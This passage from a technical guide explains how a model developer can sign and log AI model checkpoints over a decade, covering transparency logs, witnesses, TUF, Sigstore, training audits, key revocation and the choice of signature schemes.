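A website proves its identity with a certificate that a certificate authority has signed. Browsers also expect evidence that public logs have recorded the certificate, so a connection usually carries at least three signatures. Three ML-DSA-44 signatures would take 7,260 bytes. Benjamin and colleagues propose a scheme in which the authority first adds the certificate's contents to a log, which is a growing hash tree, and then signs the tree. The website sends its inclusion path with the signatures on a subtree. If a large authority signs every two seconds, each subtree covers about 2,500 certificates and a path takes 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

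A second type of certificate has no signatures. The browser downloads the tops of certain subtrees, called landmarks, in the background, and the website sends only a path to a landmark. With one landmark an hour and about 4.4 million certificates under each, the path takes 23 hashes, or 736 bytes, which is less than a third of the size of one ML-DSA-44 signature. For certificates that last seven days, the browser stores at most 338 hashes per authority, or 10,816 bytes. The path alone is more than ten times today's 64 bytes, although Ahmed reports in *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome* that the data stays close to that size.

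The specification is still a draft in an IETF working group. In December 2026 the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt linked to revision 09 in its *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) and gave early February 2027 as the target for general availability. Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery network, plans to issue the certificates from early 2027 and has applied to four of the programmes that decide which certificate authorities software trusts (Zorz, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, 2026). Chrome will support them, and Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* reports that tests between different implementations are under way. Ahmed describes an earlier trial by Chrome and Cloudflare that covered about 1,000 certificates, each with an ordinary certificate as a fallback.

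A model developer can use the design but not the format, because a checkpoint has to stay verifiable for ten years. Website certificates expire within days, and the draft lets authorities delete expired entries from their logs. Landmarks would suit the developer well. With one landmark a month, a user's software would store at most 240 hashes (7,680 bytes) over the ten years, and each path would contain at most 14 hashes. The software would need a trustworthy update every month to get the newest landmark, but users who miss an update can fall back on the signature.

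### Making the tree public

A transparency log is a public, append-only list of signed entries that anyone can audit. It uses the same growing tree, but the operator publishes the entries and signs the tree for everyone. Each signature covers the number of entries and the top, and the result is a signed tree head. (Log engineers also call it a checkpoint, which has nothing to do with model checkpoints.)

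An inclusion path proves that an entry is under a given head. Log users also need a consistency proof, which shows that a newer head contains everything under an older one, in the same order. To show that the tree with 14 leaves extends the tree with 13, the operator sends four hashes: h12, h13, [8–11] and [0–7]. The user makes two calculations:

- H([0–7], H([8–11], h12)) must equal the old top, T13.
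- H([0–7], H([8–11], H(h12, h13))) must equal the new top, T14.

If the operator had altered leaf 5, the hash [0–7] would be different, and no single value could satisfy both equations without a collision in H. The proof is 128 bytes here and at most 672 bytes (21 hashes) for a log with a million entries. The user doesn't need to download any entries.

### Catching two histories

A dishonest developer who runs its own log could keep two versions of it, one where entry 614,203 is the model the public downloads and another where it is a safer model made for an inspector. The public and the inspector would each receive signed heads, inclusion paths and consistency proofs that all pass, because each version is a valid log on its own.

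The fraud fails once somebody compares the public's head with the inspector's. If the heads cover the same number of entries but have different tops, the developer has signed contradictory statements, which anyone with its public key can confirm. If the heads have different sizes, the public or the inspector can ask for a consistency proof, which the developer can't produce.

Users rarely compare heads with one another, so independent witnesses do it for them. A witness stores the latest head it has seen from a log. When the log grows, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its signature to the new head only if the proof passes. The user's software accepts a head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

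If the software requires signatures from k of n witnesses, a developer with two conflicting histories needs 2k signatures in total. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting heads, so at least 2k − n witnesses have to sign both. The fraud therefore needs only one dishonest witness if the software requires three of five signatures, but three if it requires four of five.

Witnesses check only that the tree grows correctly. An operator could add an entry's hash without publishing the entry, and every proof would still pass. Benjamin and colleagues therefore suggest requiring signatures from mirrors, which keep a full copy of the log. If entries go missing, their numbers are still known, so users' software can reject that range. The developer could be stricter and have the software reject any checkpoint whose manifest isn't on a mirror.

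A log also helps after a key theft. If witnesses signed a tree's head last year, a thief can't insert a backdated false checkpoint into that tree. Once the developer knows roughly when the theft happened, it can tell users to accept only log entries numbered below a cut-off. Benjamin and colleagues recommend the same kind of cut-off for certificate authorities that have become untrustworthy. In the running example, the developer would lose only the checkpoints after the cut-off, instead of every checkpoint the key had ever signed, and could log the lost ones again under a new key.

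### Sigstore's Rekor

Developers can use Rekor, the public log behind Sigstore's signing software, instead of running their own. Sigstore released the current generation, v2, in October 2025 and followed it a month later with version 2.0.1, with support for witnesses. The older v1 still runs in parallel for now, and Sigstore promises in *Rekor v2 GA* to give a year's notice before v1 stops accepting entries.

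Rekor v2 stores the tree as tiles, which are fixed files that each hold a block of hashes. Any web server can deliver them, so the log is cheap to run and easy to copy. The server collects uploads into a batch, adds them to the tree together and returns each entry's inclusion path. Because entries from all of Rekor's users arrive together, a batch closes in a few seconds instead of a day.

In v2, Sigstore regularly starts a new log and freezes the old one, so ten years of a developer's checkpoints will be spread over many logs, and users' software needs the public key of each. The developer must keep the inclusion path it receives at upload, since v2 no longer offers a lookup by entry number or hash. The log also no longer supplies signed timestamps, so the signing software gets them from a separate service.

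NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* states that a log makes it impossible to produce a signature and then hide it, but this holds only for users who require a log entry. Someone with the signing key can sign a file without logging it, and software that doesn't require an inclusion path will accept it. The developer also has to monitor the log, because a thief's false release will be noticed only if someone looks for entries the developer did not make. Sigstore offers software for this.

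The developer can log every manifest or only the top hash of each daily batch. Logging every manifest lets outsiders count the checkpoints and follow each training run, which the developer may not want. Logging only the top hash commits the developer to the same checkpoints with one entry and keeps their number private, but outsiders can't detect a false manifest in the batch until someone shows them its leaf.

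### Order, gaps and what nobody logged

An entry's position in the log shows when the developer logged it, and the parent digest in the manifest shows where the checkpoint belongs in its training run. If the entry for step 9,000 comes after the entry for step 10,000, the developer either logged them in the wrong order or made one of them later. If two checkpoints have the same parent, the run branched, and a monitor can ask what happened to the other branch.

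Consecutive numbers in the manifests reveal gaps, as LMS leaf numbers do, but the developer assigns them and can drop a checkpoint before numbering the rest. The developer can make such omissions detectable by logging a plan before the run starts, such as one checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 100,000 steps. Outsiders then expect 100 entries, and the developer has to explain a run that stops at step 60,000.

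The log also helps date a checkpoint. A manifest must have existed by the time witnesses signed a log head that covers it. If the manifest includes the latest log head, it must be newer than that head, because nobody can predict a head before its entries exist. With daily batches, this narrows the manifest's date to about two days. The weights could still be much older than the manifest.

A log contains no evidence of checkpoints that the developer never logged, so the developer could secretly train a second model and use it inside the company. If users accept only logged models, an unlogged one can't pass as a genuine release, but this rule doesn't limit what the developer runs on its own machines. Even a complete log of a training run doesn't prove that the files came from that run, because the developer could train one model and log a different model's weights under the first model's step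 numbers.

### Checking that the training happened

An auditor can test that last possibility by repeating the training. *Optimistic* schemes accept the trainer's account unless someone repeats the work and gets a different result. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer and the auditor use the same dataset, batch size and random seed, so they process the same examples in the same order. Each saves the weights at a fixed interval, hashes them into leaves and builds a hash tree. If the top hashes of the two trees match, all the checkpoints match.

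If the two parties' tops differ, they compare the tops' children and keep following the leftmost branch that differs. With 1,000 checkpoints, they find the first one on which they disagree in ten rounds. Only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one is in dispute, and a third party can rerun it.

Even when the trainer and auditor are both honest, their runs on different GPUs rarely give identical weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a GPU adds numbers changes the last digits. These differences grow over thousands of steps, so the digests don't match. To prevent this, the trainer computes in higher precision than the final model needs and rounds the result of every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass. This removes most differences, but not those close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 0.1249999 and the auditor gets 0.1250001,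 rounding to two decimals gives 0.12 and 0.13. The trainer therefore records its rounding decisions in a file, which the auditor uses to round the same way.

In experiments on three types of NVIDIA GPU, this method reproduced the training of ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, exactly at 32-bit precision. A model whose training state fills 1 TB has about 700 times as many parameters as that GPT-2. The auditor also needs the training data and has to pay to repeat the whole run.

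Proof-based schemes spare the auditor this work. The trainer attaches a cryptographic proof that it computed each step correctly, and the auditor checks the proof without seeing the data. But the trainer has to do much more work to produce the proof. Kaizen, a 2024 system of this type, took more than ten minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At ten minutes a step, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost two years, and that model is several thousand times smaller than the one in the running example.

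An auditor can use less compute by rerunning only part of the training. The developer first logs the top of a hash tree over all of a run's checkpoints. The auditor then picks intervals at random, downloads the full training state at the start of each one, repeats the training and compares the result with the next logged digest. If the developer knew the auditor's choice before logging, it could train honestly in just those intervals. With 1,000 intervals, rerunning 50 takes 5% of the original training compute and means downloading 50 TB of checkpoints. If the developer tampered with ten intervals, the auditor has about a 40% chance of catching at least one. If it tampered with only one, which may be enough to insert a backdoor, the chance is 5%.

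## Certifying working keys from the root key and replacing them

Batches and logs reduce the number of signatures, but signing still requires a key, and a key that signs every day is stored on a machine that intruders can reach. The developer can keep the root key offline and use it only to sign certificates for working keys. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular key may sign certain things during a certain period. The working keys then sign the manifests or the tops of batches. Security engineers call this delegation.

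HSS is a minimal form of delegation because its root tree certifies lower trees without limiting their use. If the root key certifies one working key a year, it signs ten certificates in ten years and never signs a release. The user checks two signatures for each checkpoint, one on the certificate and one on the manifest, which is the same number as in two-level HSS.

### What a certificate contains

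A certificate for the key that signs releases in the fourth year could look like this:

```
Key:        public key W4 and its signature scheme
Holder:     Example Lab, release team
Models:     manifests under releases/
Authority:  may not certify other keys
Valid:      1 January to 31 December of year 4
Number:     4
Signature:  the root key's, over all of the above
```

The "Models" line matters because the laboratory's keys face different risks. The key for training checkpoints signs every five minutes with no person involved, so an intruder on the training cluster could probably use it. If its certificate covers only manifests under `training/`, the intruder can't use it to sign a false release. The developer could also certify a separate key for each model family.

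Without the "Authority" line, a thief who stole W4 could certify their own key with later dates and keep signing after W4 expires. The number lets the developer cancel one certificate without affecting the others. The user's software has to enforce all these limits, since a program that checks only the two signatures would accept a release signed with a training key.

### X.509 certificate chains

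The three common designs differ in what the user has to hold beforehand:

| Design | What the user holds | What the user receives for a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| X.509 | The developer's root certificate | Certificates linking the working key to the root, and a signature |
| The Update Framework | The developer's first root file and the newest version numbers seen | Current signed lists of files |
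| Sigstore | Sigstore's root file, the developer's login identity and the name of the login provider | A short-lived certificate, a signature and a log entry |

In X.509, the root key signs certificates for other keys, which may sign further certificates, down to the one for the working key. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) defines standard fields for most of the limits above. One field controls whether a key may certify others, another restricts what the key may be used for, and a third gives the address of a list of revoked certificates.

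X.509 has no standard field for model names. Its name constraints apply to the names of certificate holders, such as internet domains, so the developer has to create a separate holder name for each model family or add a private field that ordinary software can't interpret.

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010), which introduced The Update Framework, criticizes such chains mainly because each link depends on a single key. The risk is greater when software trusts the public certificate authorities, because any of them can issue a certificate in the developer's name. VeriSign once issued one in Microsoft's name to an attacker who posed as a Microsoft employee. A developer can avoid this added risk by telling users to trust only its own root certificate for its models.

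### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing software safely even when thieves hold some of the keys. According to Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos (2023), in *Artemis*, many companies use it, and a related standard protects updates for millions of cars. TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

- **Root** keys sign a list of the keys that belong to each role, including the root role itself.
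- **Targets** keys sign a list of files with their lengths and hashes.
- **Snapshot** keys sign a list of the current version number of every targets list.
- **Timestamp** keys sign the hash and version number of the current snapshot. An automated process renews this signature often, and it soon expires.

A model developer can list manifests as the target files in TUF, so TUF never handles the terabytes of weights. Holders of the targets keys can also delegate parts of the file tree to other keys. The release team's keys might cover `releases/*`, while a key on the training cluster covers `training/*`. The wildcard shouldn't match a slash, so `training/*` includes `training/a.json` but not `training/run-17/a.json`.

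A single list of a million training checkpoints would be about 130 MB, at roughly 130 bytes per entry. TUF can split the list by hashing each file's path and assigning the file to a bin by the first digits of the hash. With three hexadecimal digits there are 4,096 bins of about 244 checkpoints, so a user downloads one 32 KB list and a snapshot of about 130 KB. Samuel and colleagues had the same problem with metadata size when they tried TUF on a library of more than 8,000 Python packages. Each package had its own delegated role, and the snapshot grew to 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed.

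Each role has a threshold, the number of its keys that have to sign. A role with n keys and a threshold of t survives the theft of t − 1 keys and the loss of n − t. Samuel and colleagues suggest that two keys with a threshold of two can be enough for a small project, but then losing either key stops all signing. Three keys with a threshold of two survive one theft or one loss. The keys must be in separate places with separate passwords, or one break-in may expose them all.

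Splitting the roles also limits what a thief can do. The table adapts the analysis by Samuel and colleagues and assumes that the thief holds enough keys to meet the threshold and can also intercept the user's downloads:

| Roles whose keys the thief holds | Can pass off a false model | Can hide new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the other lists expire |
| Snapshot | No | No |
| Targets | No | No |
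| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root list expires |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root list expires |
| Root | Yes | Yes |

The "No" for targets does not hold if a server automatically signs a new snapshot whenever the targets list changes, because a thief with the targets keys can upload a false list and the server will sign a snapshot that includes it. TUF's rules therefore forbid automated keys in any role that decides which files users install. Automatically signing a training checkpoint every five minutes breaks that rule. The developer could have a person approve one batch a day, or accept the risk for files under `training/`.

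### Sigstore's identity certificates

With Sigstore, the developer doesn't keep a working key at all. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the procedure:

1. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming the account.
2. The signing software makes a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that ties the key to the account, and records it in a public log.
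4. The software signs the manifest, and Rekor logs the signature and the certificate.

The software keeps the signing key only in memory. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Hashing 1 TB can take most of an hour, so the signer should hash the files before requesting the certificate.

The user has to specify which account should have signed. The verification command in Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025) takes both the identity and the login provider, because an account name proves nothing unless the user knows which provider checked it. For automated signing on GitHub, the identity is the address of a workflow file, including the organisation, repository and branch. Over ten years, a developer may well rename one of these or move to another service, and users would then need a list of old and new identities with the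 dates for each.

The user's root of trust is Sigstore's key set, which does not belong to the developer. An attacker can issue certificates in any developer's name by controlling Fulcio, or sign as one developer by controlling that developer's login account. Both attacks leave entries in the public logs, but someone has to look for them. The developer can keep its own root by listing its permitted Sigstore identities in a TUF file that its root keys authorise. Sigstore points to a proposal for this combination.

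### A three-tier draft for AI models

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes three tiers of keys for AI developers. A root key stays in an HSM for years and certifies model signing keys. Each model family has its own signing key, which lasts for months and signs statements about weights and deployments. Inference keys last for days or weeks and sign the model's outputs. The document is a single-author Internet-Draft published in March 2026 that expired on 2 October 2026, so a developer can borrow the structure but shouldn't expect other software to support it.

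Only the root key and the model signing keys matter for checkpoints, but the draft gives replacement and revocation steps only for inference keys. When an inference key is stolen, the developer removes it from a published list, and users must then reject everything signed with it. If the same rule applied to model signing keys, users would also have to reject every genuine release signed with the stolen key before the theft.

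### When a thief takes the fourth key

Suppose the developer certifies one working key a year and uses each to sign 100 releases, spread evenly over the year. In mid-November of the fourth year, it discovers that an intruder has had access to the signing machine since 1 July. Even if the intruder did not copy the key, they may have used the machine to sign malicious files. Samuel and colleagues report that in August 2008 an attacker signed malicious versions of the OpenSSH program with Red Hat's key, although the company believed its special hardware had kept the key itself safe.

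The developer certifies a replacement key and publishes a revocation, which the root key signs, stating that nobody should trust signatures made with the fourth key after 1 July. The releases then fall into five groups:

| Releases | Signed with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | Keys 1 to 3 | Trusted |
| 301–350 | Key 4, with proof of a date before 1 July | Trusted |
| 351–387 | Key 4, after 1 July | Rejected until the developer signs them again |
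| 388–400 | Replacement key | Trusted |
| 401–1,000 | Keys 5 to 10 | Trusted |

The 37 releases in the third row are genuine, but users can't distinguish them from the intruder's forgeries. The developer can check their manifests against records that the intruder could not change, such as a public log, and then sign those manifests with the replacement key without rehashing the weights.

Without proof of when each manifest was signed, all 87 releases signed with the fourth key would be in doubt, since a thief who has the key can backdate a manifest. If the developer had used a single key for all ten years, all 387 releases so far would be in doubt.

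### Proof of when a signature was made

A timestamp authority is a service that confirms when data existed. In the protocol described in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the developer sends the authority a hash of the signature. The authority signs that hash together with the current time and a serial number, and returns the result as a token. It never sees the model. The user then makes four checks:

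1. The root key signed the certificate, and the working key signed the manifest.
2. The token is genuine and covers this signature.
3. The time in the token is within the certificate's dates.
4. If the developer has revoked the key, the time in the token is before the theft.

The token must cover the signature, not just the manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could get a token for a false manifest in March, steal the key in July and use it to sign the manifest, and the signature would appear to predate the theft.

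The user checks the certificate's dates against the timestamp token instead of today's date, so a release from the second year still passes in the ninth. Sigstore's *Security Model* explains that without proof of the signing time, the developer has to sign every artifact again before its certificate expires. A transparency log entry can replace the token if witnesses have signed a dated log head that covers the entry.

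The result depends on the date of the theft, which the developer may not know. The developer should choose the earliest plausible date, even though this means re-signing more releases. A dishonest developer could also invent a theft to disown a release it regrets. Adams and colleagues note that a policy can set a deadline for reporting a theft, so a cautious user could wait until the deadline passes before relying on a new release.

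The authority's key can be stolen too, and then nobody can trust its tokens unless a complete record shows which ones are genuine. Getting tokens from two authorities protects against this, because a thief would need to forge both. The authority's key also weakens with age, and before it becomes too weak, the developer needs new tokens that cover the old ones. The developer can put all the old tokens in a hash tree and get a single new token for the root hash.

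### Revocation for users who are offline

A user can reject a revoked key only after learning of the revocation. Someone who runs models on an isolated network may not hear of it for months, and an attacker who controls a user's connection can block the revocation notice.

The certificate's expiry date limits the damage even if the news never reaches a user. In the example, the intruder can get genuine timestamps for false releases from 1 July until the fourth key's certificate expires on 31 December. An offline user would accept those releases but reject any signed later. With monthly certificates, this window is at most a month, and the root key signs 120 certificates in ten years. The developer could sign a year's worth in one session, as long as it stores the future working keys away from the signing machine. With Sigstore, a stolen signing key is usable for only minutes, but a thief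 who controls the login account can keep getting new certificates.

The developer can also ship the current revocation list with every release, so that anyone who carries a new model onto an isolated network brings the list too. The user's software keeps the newest list it has seen. An attacker could pair a false model with an old list, so each list needs an expiry date. The machine's clock must also be accurate, because someone who sets it back can make an old list look current.

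TUF instead has users trust only the current targets list, so when a working key is stolen, the developer replaces the key and signs a new list of the releases it knows are genuine. Users don't need proof of when the developer signed each release, but they do need the current list, which an isolated user may not have.

### Forward-secure signatures

Forward security protects earlier signatures without any outside record. An LMS signer could get it by erasing old seeds if NIST allowed that. Other schemes apply the same idea to periods of time, with a new signing key for each period under one lasting public key. If each period is a year, someone who steals the key in the fourth year can't sign for the first three.

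Itkis and Reyzin (2001), in *Forward-Secure Signatures with Optimal Signing and Verifying*, do this with modular arithmetic. The public key contains a number n, which is the product of two secret primes, and a number v. Each period has its own public exponent. For three years with exponents e₁, e₂ and e₃, the signer starts with a secret t₁ that satisfies

t₁^(e₁e₂e₃) = 1/v (mod n),

and erases the two primes. The signing keys, all computed modulo n, are:

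- Year 1: s₁ = t₁^(e₂e₃). The signer also computes t₂ = t₁^(e₁) and erases t₁.
- Year 2: s₂ = t₂^(e₃). The signer also computes t₃ = t₂^(e₂) and erases s₁ and t₂.
- Year 3: s₃ = t₃.

Raising any year's key to that year's exponent gives 1/v, so one public key works for all three years. A thief in the second year gets s₂ and t₃, but signing for the first year would require the e₁-th root of 1/v, and nobody knows a feasible way to compute that on an ordinary computer without the primes. Signing and verifying each take two short exponentiations, and the time to generate or update a key grows with the number of periods.

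The developer can get much the same protection from yearly working keys by destroying each one, including any backups, when its year ends. This protection fails if a thief gets the offline root key, because the thief can then certify a new key for any past year.

A forward-secure signature doesn't prove when it was made. A thief who takes the key in the fourth year can compute the keys for all later years, and can still produce fourth-year signatures in the eighth year. Itkis and Reyzin therefore say the developer must revoke everything from the period of the break-in onwards. In the example, releases 1–300 remain valid, but releases 301–350 can be kept only with timestamps.

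Daily periods would narrow the gap, but the developer would still need to know the day of the theft. Suppose it revokes the key from 1 July, but the thief took it on 1 June. With forward security alone, the thief can go on making signatures for June for years, and users will accept them. If users also require timestamps, the only false releases they will accept are those the thief timestamped before July.

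### Old models with valid signatures

In a rollback attack, the attacker serves an old, validly signed version in place of the current one. Suppose a mirror keeps offering release 640 after the developer has withdrawn it and published release 641. Revoking the key that signed release 640 would stop this, but would also invalidate other releases signed with that key.

As a defence, TUF numbers every list and has the user's software record the numbers. To withdraw release 640, the developer removes it from the targets list, raises the list's version from 88 to 89, and signs a new snapshot and timestamp. Software that has recorded version 89 rejects version 88.

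A user who hasn't seen version 89, or who has just installed the software, has no newer version to compare with the old lists, so the mirror can replay a complete set of them until the old timestamp expires. If mirrors copy the developer's files once a day, Samuel and colleagues advise a timestamp that lasts at least one to two days, so the mirror could hide the withdrawal for about that long.

A thief with the timestamp and snapshot keys could publish an extremely high version number, making the user's software treat every genuine list as a rollback. To recover, the developer replaces both sets of keys in the root list, and the user's software then deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot.

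Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this constant renewal, or "heartbeat", by far the most controversial part of TUF, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. If the developer closes down or its timestamp server fails, users' software will stop accepting the lists, even though nothing is wrong with the models. Researchers may also want to use an old checkpoint on purpose. The developer can therefore separate whether a checkpoint is genuine from whether people should still use it. A certificate, signature and timestamp show that a checkpoint is genuine for as long as the scheme is secure. TUF also lets the developer attach its own data to each entry, so it can keep release 640 on the list marked "withdrawn" and have the user's software refuse to deploy it.

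### Replacing the root key

The developer may need to replace the root key because a keyholder leaves, someone steals one of several root keys, or the signature scheme becomes too weak. The basic method is to sign the new root key with the old one, so that software trusting the old key can accept the new one automatically.

TUF requires each new version of the root list to be signed with both the old and the new keys. If version 1 has a threshold of two and version 2 has a threshold of three, version 2 needs signatures from at least two of the old keys and three of the new ones. The old keys authorise the change, and the new signatures show that the new keys work. The user's software accepts only the next version in sequence, so a user who installed version 1 and returns years later has to download every version since and check each against the one before. The developer has to keep all of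 them available, and should include them with its releases for offline users.

The developer should destroy the old signing keys after each replacement. Otherwise, a thief who obtains enough of them can sign a false version 2, which would fool any user who still has version 1.

The threshold also protects against theft. Sigstore's five root keyholders are at different organisations and places and keep their keys offline, and three of them must sign any change. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of getting each key before the developer replaces it. If the thefts are independent, the chance that the thief gets three or more of the five is about 1 in 100,000. If the thief gets only one or two, the developer can safely replace them using the remaining keys.

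A thief with enough root keys can sign a new root list containing only their own keys. Users' software can't tell this list from the developer's replacement and will accept whichever arrives first. The developer then needs another trusted channel to deliver a new root key, such as an update to the software that contains the old one. TUF's specification describes safe recovery from such a theft as "nearly impossible", partly because the attacker may already have installed malware on users' machines.

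Timestamp authorities and independent log witnesses have their own keys, so their evidence is still reliable after the theft. The thief can certify a key with dates in the second year and sign a false release with it, but can't get a genuine timestamp from that year. If users learn the date of the theft through the other channel, they can still trust releases with timestamps from before that date.

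## Choosing a signature scheme for a long release history

Even if nobody steals a signing key, someone may learn to compute it from the public key. This is a real risk over ten years, so the developer needs schemes that are likely to stay secure that long. Ordinary schemes such as ECDSA, Ed25519 and ML-DSA are a more obvious choice than trees of one-time keys, because a single key can sign millions of checkpoints and the developer doesn't have to build anything in advance or keep a record of used keys.

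### How ordinary keys work

ECDSA is the most common scheme, usually on an elliptic curve called P-256. The curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them, and everyone knows a starting point G. The signing key is a secret number d. The public key is the point Q = d·G, which means G added to itself d times. To sign a digest z, the signer does three things, with all arithmetic modulo the number of points on the curve:

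1. Pick a secret number k, compute the point k·G and call its horizontal coordinate r.
2. Compute s = (z + r·d)/k.
3. Publish r and s, 64 bytes in total.

The verifier computes (z/s)·G + (r/s)·Q. For a genuine signature this equals k·G, so its x-coordinate must be r. A forger would have to find d from Q, which is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. For P-256, the best general method on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 operations, but a large quantum computer could solve the problem quickly. Ed25519, a similar scheme on another 256-bit curve, has the same weakness.

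ECDSA keys also have a reuse problem. Each signature (r, s) on a digest z uses a secret number k. If a signer uses the same k for two digests, anyone can compute k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂) and then the signing key d = (s₁·k − z₁)/r. Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3. Careful software now derives k from the signing key and the digest, so the signer still doesn't need to keep a record of past signatures.

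ML-DSA, a NIST standard meant to resist quantum computers, relies on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors. The public key contains t = A·s₁ + s₂, where A is a public matrix and the secrets s₁ and s₂ have small entries. If s₂ were not added, anyone could solve for s₁ with school algebra, but the small errors make every known method extremely slow. Each entry of A is a polynomial with 256 coefficients instead of a single number, which makes the keys much smaller but also gives attackers a pattern to exploit. Cryptographers call such systems structured lattices.

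### What the trees offer in return

All these schemes sign a digest, so they fail if the hash function fails. ECDSA also fails if somebody solves the discrete logarithm problem, and ML-DSA if somebody solves its lattice problem. LMS, HSS and SLH-DSA depend only on the hash function, so they avoid this second way to fail.

The table compares the schemes for the running example. It uses the largest version of ML-DSA, the version of SLH-DSA with the shortest signatures, and LMS and HSS with a 192-bit hash and 256-position chains. The sizes for LMS and HSS include the 4-byte count of tree levels.

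| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Time to sign | Capacity | Signer must track used keys | Assumption besides the hash function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Under 1 ms | No practical limit | No | Elliptic-curve discrete logarithms |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | About 1 ms | No practical limit | No | Structured lattices |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | About 0.2 s | 2^64 signatures | No | None |
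| LMS, height 20 | 52 bytes | 1,144 bytes | Under 1 ms | 1,048,576 signatures | Yes | None |
| HSS, height 15 over 10 | 52 bytes | 1,972 bytes | About 1 ms | 33.6 million signatures | Yes | None |

The LMS and HSS times assume that the signer stores its trees instead of rebuilding them.

Batch signing works with all five schemes. With one batch a day, each checkpoint needs a path of nine hashes (288 bytes) as well as the shared signature:

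| Scheme | One checkpoint, signed alone | One checkpoint, in a daily batch | All million, signed alone | All million, in daily batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 352 bytes | 64 MB | 32 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 4,915 bytes | 4.6 GB | 49 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 8,144 bytes | 7.9 GB | 61 MB |
| LMS, height 20 | 1,144 bytes | 1,432 bytes | 1.1 GB | 36 MB |
| HSS, height 15 over 10 | 1,972 bytes | 2,260 bytes | 2.0 GB | 39 MB |

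Batches also remove the cost of slow signing. A million SLH-DSA signatures take about 55 hours of processor time, while 3,650 take 12 minutes.

These differences in signature size hardly matter beside 1 TB of weights. SLH-DSA-256s, the most conservative small-signature version of SLH-DSA, produces 29,792-byte signatures. At one gigabit per second, the weights take 2.2 hours to download and the signature takes a quarter of a millisecond. A million of these signatures would fill 30 GB, or 3% of the size of one checkpoint. Size matters only to someone who checks many signatures without downloading the weights, and batching solves that problem. The developer can therefore choose a scheme based on how long its assumptions are likely to hold and how easily the signer can make a fatal mistake.

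### The assumptions in December 2026

AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in the second half of 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. No production system was at risk.

An attack on elliptic curves followed in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had independently disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain search problems take exponential time. Researchers in Bochum used the disproof to design a faster way to compute discrete logarithms on an ordinary computer, as reported in Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. For a curve over a b-bit prime, the expected time is

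2^(c · b/(log b)^(1/4)),

where c is a constant that the researchers did not calculate. For P-256 the exponent is about 152c. If c is 1, the new method is slower than the old one, which takes 2^128 operations. If c is one half, it takes 2^76, which a rich attacker might manage. The formula alone cannot settle whether P-256 is safe. For the larger curve P-384 the exponent is about 224c, so whatever c is, P-384 holds up better.

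On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the basis of ML-DSA. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, gives its running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, k is the rank (roughly, the number of polynomials in a secret) and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. Earlier attacks take time exponential in n, so doubling n squares their cost. For the new attack, doubling n adds far less. If poly(k) were 1, going from 256 to 512 coefficients would raise the cost only from 2^64 to 2^81.

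ML-DSA, however, gains strength by raising k while keeping n at 256, and the factor poly(k) enormously increases the number of operations the new attack needs. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-DSA. The older attacks need far fewer operations and are already out of reach. The panel expects cryptographers to improve the new attack soon, but it isn't known whether the improvements will reach real key sizes.

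The Block's *'A complete nothingburger': Anthropic releases lattice cryptography research* (2026) reports that Anthropic still rates ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms, but that its lattice cryptography research lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The article also reports that Ethereum researcher Justin Drake said the release vindicated Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to rely on hash functions alone. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) advises organisations already using ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a rushed key change is more likely to cause harm than the attack is.

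### What officials have and have not disclosed

Two days after the lattice papers, NSA told the owners of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", which AI companies had disclosed. These discoveries are separate from the published lattice results. In a joint statement the same day with the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA, NSA said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

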